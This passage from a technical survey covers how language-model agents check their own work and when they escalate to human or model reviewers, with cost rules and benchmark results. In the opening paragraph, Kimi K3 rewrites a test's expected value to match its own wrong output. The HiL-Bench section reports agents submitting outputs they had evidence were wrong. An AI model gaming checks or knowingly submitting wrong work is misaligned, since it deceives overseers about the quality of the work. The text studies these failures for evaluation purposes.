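The Kimi K3 case in the fourth row shows why exposure and repair need separate counts. The task was to calculate the stress in a material after it had permanently deformed. The test had the right expected value, so it exposed the error. Kimi K3 then replaced that value with a calculation that reproduced its own wrong output, and the revised tests passed. The unchanged program failed three of the five checks in the independent evaluation. In Luo and colleagues' terms, this would be an exposed error that the agent didn't repair.

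All 249 submissions included a check. SimpleAgent, the framework used for 146 of them, required it. Its prompt told the model to write and run tests, and it rejected any submission unless the model had run some code and the latest run had finished without an error. The other 103 came from OpenHands, which had no such submission rule, so their checks are better evidence of the models' habits. SimpleAgent didn't require the submitted program to be the one the model had tested, and 14 of the 15 cases of untested changes came from SimpleAgent.

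The percentages cover only failed submissions. Successful programs may have had equally narrow tests, so the percentages can't show how much a weakness raises the risk of failure. The judges could also see the reference program and the evaluation results, which makes it easy to call a set of tests inadequate for leaving out the case that failed.

Hamdi and colleagues also measured directly whether models can write tests that distinguish correct programs from faulty ones. A test succeeded only if it accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones prepared for it. Claude Fable 5.1 was the best of 15 models at writing the programs (87.1% correct), but only 49.9% of its tests succeeded. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote correct programs 54.1% of the time, yet 74.3% of its tests succeeded. Skill at a task is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will check it. The models wrote these tests without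 running them, and the tests targeted prepared faults, so the scores may not carry over to the models' own errors.

### Reporting the chain with counts

Counts at every stage make it easier to see where most errors get through than rates with different denominators do. The next table gives these counts for the running example and two of the agents that Luo and colleagues studied. The agents' counts are reconstructed from the published percentages and may be off by one or two. For the running example, suppose that six of the 60 checks on right candidates raise a false alarm and that the model keeps its answer each time.

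| | Running example | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong candidates** | 200 | 205 | 133 |
| Model requested a check | 90 | 205 | 133 |
| Check exposed the error | 60 | 143 | 66 |
| Model repaired the exposed error | 45 | 34 | 50 |
| **Right candidates** | 800 | 28 | 129 |
| Model requested a check | 60 | 28 | 129 |
| Check raised a false alarm | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| Model broke the answer | 0 | not published | not published |

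Luo and colleagues replayed only candidates that the agent had checked, so every candidate in the agents' columns has a check. This restriction excludes just 13 of the 2,562 candidates from all ten agents.

The three models fail to correct errors at different stages. The model in the running example never requests a check on 110 of its 200 wrong candidates, so it would gain most from training to request more checks. Such training would not help the other two. Qwen3.5-9B exposes most of its errors but fails to repair 109 of them. GPT-5.5 repairs most of the errors it exposes, and the largest group it leaves uncorrected is the 67 errors that its first checks miss.

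The counts should also add up to the final result. In the running example, 800 right candidates plus 45 repairs make 845 right answers. GPT-5.5 had 129 right candidates and about 50 repairs, or about 179 in total, but 210 of its 267 trajectories ended right. At most five of the other 31 can come from trajectories without a replayed candidate, so at least about 26 trajectories with wrong candidates must have ended right even though the first round of checks hadn't exposed the error, presumably because the agent kept working or checked again later.

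A fuller table would give these cases their own row. It would also need a row between exposure and repair for errors the agent noticed, since an agent that overlooks a failed test needs different training from one that sees the failure but can't fix the fault.

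## Requests to people and other paid checkers

Most of the checks described so far took only computing time. When a person does the checking, each needless request takes paid time that could have gone to another case. Whether a model requests review too often or too rarely depends on how much a review costs and how much harm an error does.

### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a reviewer finds and corrects every error. A review costs *R* and an uncorrected error costs *L*. If a candidate has a probability *p* of being wrong, asking costs *R*, and not asking costs *p* × *L* on average. Asking is therefore cheaper when

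*p* > *R* ÷ *L*.

If an error costs four times as much as a review, the model should ask for one whenever its chance of being wrong is above 25%. The threshold drops to 10% if an error costs ten times as much.

The next table applies this to the running example, with a review cost of 1. The last row uses the "eager" version of the model from the signal detection table.

| Policy | Reviews | Errors missed | Total if an error costs 4 | Total if an error costs 10 |
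|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own requests | 150 | 110 | 590 | 1,250 |
| Always asking | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Never asking | 0 | 200 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Same ability, asking more readily | 625 | 15 | 685 | 775 |

Of the candidates on which the model asked for a check, 60% were wrong, compared with 12.9% of the others. If an error costs 4 times as much as a review, a review is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 25%, so only the candidates on which the model asked for a check are worth reviewing. If an error costs 10 times as much, the threshold falls to 10%, and the others are worth reviewing too. The model's policy costs less than both always asking and never asking if an error costs between about 1.7 and 7.7 times as much as a review.

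At an error cost of 10, always asking beats the model's own policy, but the eager version beats both. The model can distinguish its candidates well enough to save money at that error cost, but it asks too rarely. Whether a recall of 45% is good therefore depends on the costs.

For any policy, the average cost per attempt is

*R* × [*e* × recall + (1 − *e*) × needless-request rate] + *L* × *e* × (1 − recall),

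where *e* is the error rate. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), on workflows where a cheap screening model decides what a larger model reviews, uses the same three rates. It takes the error rate from ordinary work, not from planted errors. Its condition for saving money compares the cost of screening with the cost of the reviews avoided, and it treats missed errors separately. A screener that passed everything would easily meet that condition, so a full comparison also needs the second half of the formula.

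### Reviewers who make mistakes

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works out the rule for a small model that can hand its task to a stronger but fallible one. If the stronger model is right with probability *q*, handing over costs *R* + (1 − *q*) × *L* on average. It is worthwhile when

*p* > (1 − *q*) + *R* ÷ *L*.

This is equivalent to the rule You and colleagues used to score requests to an expert. With a reviewer who is right 90% of the time and an error cost of 10, the threshold rises from 10% to 20%, which reverses the result in the table. Always asking now costs 2,000 and leaves 100 errors, while the model's own policy costs 1,400 and leaves 125.

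That calculation assumes the reviewer replaces the candidate answer with a new one, which makes a tenth of the right answers wrong. If the reviewer instead misses a tenth of the errors but never makes a right answer wrong, the threshold rises only from 10% to about 11%. Always asking then costs 1,200, which is still less than the 1,340 for the model's policy. Anyone who uses the rule should therefore measure both how often reviewers miss errors and how often they make right answers wrong.

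The rule also depends on a good estimate of *p*. Shaikh simulated a small model that was right 60% of the time and could hand tasks to a stronger model that was right 90% of the time. When 30% of the small model's wrong attempts produced the same signals as right ones, the share of tasks handed over fell from 47% to 37%, and accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. A simulation can't measure how common such confidently wrong attempts are in real models, but a better threshold would not help with them, because no threshold can separate them from right attempts.

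People also get tired. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as requests accumulate, so a needless request makes later reviews worse. The best threshold for requesting a review then depends on how many requests the reviewer has already handled.

When reviewers can see only a fixed share of the work, *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that the order in which cases are sent should depend on the chance of an error, whether a review could fix it, how much harm it would do and what the review costs. In the paper's benchmark, when 20% of the outputs were reviewed, this ranking nearly tied with a ranking by risk alone on one measure of wrong answers left exposed. It did better on another measure, but that advantage depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error a reviewer can act on.

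### Testing models on the cost rule

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested whether language models follow the rule for a perfect reviewer. They built four main tasks from records of human decisions. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would rate higher. In a fifth task, the models predicted whom a person would save in an unavoidable car accident. The six models that attempted this task passed 68% to 100% of the cases to a human, whether or not they were given information about their likely accuracy.

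The researchers tested eight models, two each from the Qwen3.5, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families. Each model made a prediction, was shown it again, and chose whether to act on it or escalate it to a human. The prompt usually included a hint from a simple statistical model, for instance that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 were approved. The hint indicated how accurate a prediction would be in such cases, so the researchers could see how the model responded to a known chance of error.

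Every model escalated less often as the stated accuracy rose, but the models' overall escalation rates were very different. To compare them, the researchers fitted a straight line to each model's results and found the accuracy at which that model would escalate half the time.

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
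| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% |

A figure above 100% means that the line predicts escalation in more than half of cases even when the model is certain to be right. Model size didn't explain the differences, since the larger Qwen model escalated more readily than the smaller one, while the larger GPT-5 model escalated less readily. The prompts in these runs didn't mention costs, so none of the thresholds was wrong. But if an organisation replaced one model with another, its staff could end up reviewing far more or far fewer cases of the same kind.

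The researchers then removed the hint and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. If a model escalated as often as it had with a stated accuracy of 90%, they inferred a self-estimate of 90%. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an inferred self-estimate of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but its self-estimate was up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on Wikipedia comments. The method assumes that removing the hint changes only the model's estimate of its accuracy. If seeing a stated error rate itself makes a model escalate more often, part of the apparent overconfidence comes from removing the hint.

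The researchers tested whether the models could follow a stated penalty by adding the sentence "Implementing a wrong answer costs 4× more than escalating." With that penalty, a model should escalate whenever its accuracy is below 75%. They also varied how much the model reasoned before answering. The table gives the share of decisions that matched this rule.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
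|---|---|---|
| No price, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Price stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Price stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

In the first and third rows, the models are scored against a price they weren't told, so the second and fourth rows make the fairest comparison. With the price stated, more reasoning raised the match by 14.9 points for Qwen and 11.3 for GPT-5-mini. This may help explain why the models that You and colleagues tested with reasoning off responded so badly to prices.

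Fine-tuning helped most. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked responses that read the accuracy from the hint, multiplied the error rate by the price, and compared the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model matched the rule in 98.3% to 100% of cases, across prices from 2 to 50 and on the film task, which was not used in training.

Without the hint, the match fell to about 84%. The model kept using the formula but made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. At very high or low prices, a rough guess is enough to reach the right decision, but at a price of 4 the match was only 48% to 68%. The model had learned to apply the cost rule to a number in the prompt, not to estimate its own chance of being wrong.

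The experiment also scores each decision by the accuracy on that type of case, not by whether the particular prediction was wrong. A model that escalated every case in a difficult category would score perfectly, like Model A in the within-problem comparison. The results are therefore good evidence about how readily a model asks and how prices affect this, but little evidence about whether it asks when its prediction is actually wrong.

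### HiL-Bench: asking for missing information

HiL-Bench has no stated price for asking a question, but it penalises questions that don't help. Trinh and colleagues had annotators plant 1,131 flaws in 150 programming tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 150 database tasks from BIRD, usually three to five per task. Of these flaws, 42% were missing information, as in a request to count "quick pit stops" with no time limit to define "quick". Another 36% were ambiguous requests, and 22% were contradictions, as in a question about northern California schools that names southern ones.

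Tasks were kept only if the reference models almost never solved them without asking (at most 5% of the time) and at least one model usually solved them when given all the missing information. Many of the gaps in the information become apparent only while the model is working on the task. In database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database, but 11% when it had only the task description.

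Agents ask questions through a tool called ask_human. Another language model, Llama-3.3-70B, compares each question with a list of the task's gaps. It returns the stored answer if the question targets one of them, and otherwise returns "irrelevant question". Against human labels, this judge had 97% precision and 91% recall, so it rejected some valid questions. Trinh and colleagues explain on the benchmark's leaderboard that the instructions tell agents a knowledgeable person is available and to use the tool for anything they can't resolve. The test therefore measures how well agents follow an instruction to ask when necessary, which is easier than thinking to ask unprompted.

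The main score, Ask-F1, is the F1 score (the harmonic mean) of two rates:

- Precision is the number of questions that target a gap ÷ the number of questions asked.
- Recall is the number of gaps resolved ÷ the number of gaps in the task.

An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of five gaps has a recall of 80%, a precision of 8% and an Ask-F1 of 14.5%. The next table combines both kinds of task. "Solved" means that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

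| Model | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 53% | 53% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40% | 49% | 44% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 48% | 43% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 50% | 42% | 27% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62% | 29% | 40% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 25% | 34% | 9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 23% | 42% | 30% | 21% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 56% | 18% | 28% | 4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 19% | 28% | 23% | 8% |
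| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41% | 12% | 19% | 7% |

The averages combine very different results for the two kinds of task. Claude Opus 4.6 had a recall of 61% and a precision of 54% on database tasks, but only 35% and 26% on programming tasks. GPT-5.5 was the only model to find more than half the gaps in the programming tasks. It solved 32% of those tasks, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 15%.

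Ask-F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, regardless of how much it costs to answer a question or miss a gap. GPT-5.4 has a higher Ask-F1 than GLM-5.1 but solved fewer than half as many tasks. If each resolved gap took one useful question, the published rates imply that GPT-5.4 asked about 530 questions and resolved 280 gaps, while GLM-5.1 asked about 2,050 and resolved 470. GLM-5.1 is therefore the cheaper choice if missing a gap costs more than about eight times as much as answering a question. Like any F1 score, Ask-F1 can also be high for indiscriminate asking when there are many gaps to find, although an agent must still aim each question at a specific gap.

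Counting gaps also understates the harm of missing one, because an agent must resolve every gap to solve the task. An agent that asks three good questions but guesses the answer to a fourth will usually fail and waste the three answers it received.

Models sometimes notice a problem without asking about it. Trinh and colleagues had another model classify more than 3,600 failures. On database tasks with the tool available, 20 of Claude Opus 4.6's failures involved pursuing the wrong goal or inventing information. In eight of those, the agent had explicit evidence that its output was wrong but submitted it anyway. *HiL-Bench*, a company blog post (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), highlights a figure of 45% for this behaviour, but that figure is nine of 20 failures in runs without the tool, when the agent had no way to ask.

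#### Training on the score

Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-32B to ask better questions, with separate versions for database and programming tasks. Each version trained on 120 tasks. The model gained 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it also received points equal to the share of gaps it had found.

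Under these rewards, a useful new question in a task with four gaps earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points, so asking raises the expected score if the question has more than about a 15% chance of finding a gap. A developer whose experts charge more for their time would need a larger penalty for useless questions.

Elfeki and colleagues report that training raised Ask-F1 by 28 points on database tasks and 17 on programming tasks. Precision and recall both improved, so the model wasn't just asking more questions. Each version also improved on the kind of task it hadn't trained on, though by less. These results are encouraging, but the researchers tested only 30 tasks of each kind, and every task was missing information. They didn't test whether the trained model would refrain from asking when nothing was missing, which matters because rewards for asking can also teach a model to ask every time.

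#### What carries over to reasoning errors

HiL-Bench's ground truth marks gaps in the task rather than mistakes in reasoning, so its scores don't estimate request recall or precision. The two kinds of problem also require different responses. A model can find a wrong subtraction by rechecking its work, but not a time limit that someone had in mind but never stated.

Researchers could still use this design by stopping an agent just after a known mistake and giving it a simulated reviewer that has a description of the fault. The reviewer would reveal the fault only if the agent asked about the relevant part of the work. This would test whether requests are specific enough to save a person's time, which a record of whether the agent asked can't show. As with other planted errors, the study would need matching cases without the error, with the reviewer still available. HiL-Bench already has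 complete versions of its tasks, so researchers could add the same control there.

### Using a cheap check to ration a costly one

A system can decide when to request a check without relying on the model. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that first score each response from 0 to 1 using a check that takes few resources. The system then accepts the response, rejects it, or sends it to a second, more resource-intensive check whose verdict it treats as correct. Rejecting a response without the second check makes sense when the model can easily try again.

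They measure three things:

- **Incorrect acceptance** is the share of wrong responses that the system accepts without a costly check.
- **Incorrect rejection** is the share of right responses that it rejects without a costly check.
- **Costly-check frequency** is the share of all responses that it sends to the costly check.

If the cheap score is calibrated, so that 70% of responses with a score of 0.7 are right, the best policy has two thresholds. Suppose that wrongly accepting a response and wrongly rejecting one each cost four times as much as a paid check. The system should then accept responses that score above 0.75, reject those that score below 0.25 and check the rest. The upper threshold follows from the cost rule, because a response that scores 0.75 has a 25% chance of being wrong, which makes the expected cost of accepting it equal to the cost of a check.

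Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. If 80% of responses are right, a score that is always 0.8 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate right responses from wrong ones. A useful score also has to be near 0 or 1 often enough for the system to skip the costly check safely.

#### The guarantee

In practice, the cheap score may be badly calibrated, and the tasks may change over time. Kiyani and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm that adjusts both thresholds after each costly check. If it has been accepting too many wrong responses, it raises the upper threshold. It also sends a small random share of the responses it would have accepted or rejected to the costly check, for the same reason that an evaluator audits unchecked answers.

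The operator sets a target for each error rate. The researchers prove that, with high probability, neither rate exceeds its target by more than a margin that shrinks as cases accumulate. The proof makes no assumptions about the quality of the cheap score or the order of the tasks.

The margin can be very large, however. Suppose the algorithm randomly checks 10% of confident cases and adjusts its thresholds with a step size of 0.05. After 200 wrong responses, a 95% guarantee allows incorrect acceptance to exceed its target by about 94 percentage points, so it guarantees almost nothing. After 10,000 wrong responses, the margin is about 10 points. The guarantee also doesn't limit the number of costly checks. It covers only the average over all responses, so, as Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't control error rates for particular kinds of task.

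#### The tests

On mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, with both targets at 5%, the final error rates were between 4.3% and 5.3%, much closer to their targets than the formula requires. GPT-4o-mini wrote the solutions, and DeepSeek-Chat gave the cheap score. For the costly check, GPT-4o compared the answer with an answer key. No people took part, so the experiment didn't test the effects of reviewers' mistakes or fatigue.

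The number of checks the algorithm saved depended on how well the score separated right solutions from wrong ones. On the hardest problems, a right solution scored higher than a wrong one 74% of the time, compared with 88% on the easiest set. Checking every solution to the hard problems gave 63.5% accuracy with an average of 2.8 checks per problem, while the algorithm reached 60% with two checks per problem.

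The other test used small Sudoku puzzles. GPT-4o-mini proposed one number at a time, and a program with access to the solution served as the costly check.

| Policy | Puzzles solved | Costly checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap score only | 33.6% | 0 |
| Both targets at 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Both targets at 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Both targets at 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Check every move | 44.2% | 5.32 |

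With targets of 1%, the algorithm solved nearly as many puzzles as checking every move, with 46% fewer checks. The table also shows that the benefit of extra checks falls quickly. Going from the score alone to targets of 10% takes about 23 checks for each additional puzzle solved, while going from targets of 1% to checking every move takes about 220. If a person did the checking, that last step would be worthwhile only if solving one more puzzle were worth more than about 220 checks.

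These experiments test systems that use a second model's score, so they don't show whether the model that wrote the answers could recognise its own errors. They still provide a practical standard for judging a model's own requests. If selecting answers by the second model's score catches more errors with the same number of reviews, the system should use that score to decide which answers to send to a reviewer, even if the model's own requests are much better than random.
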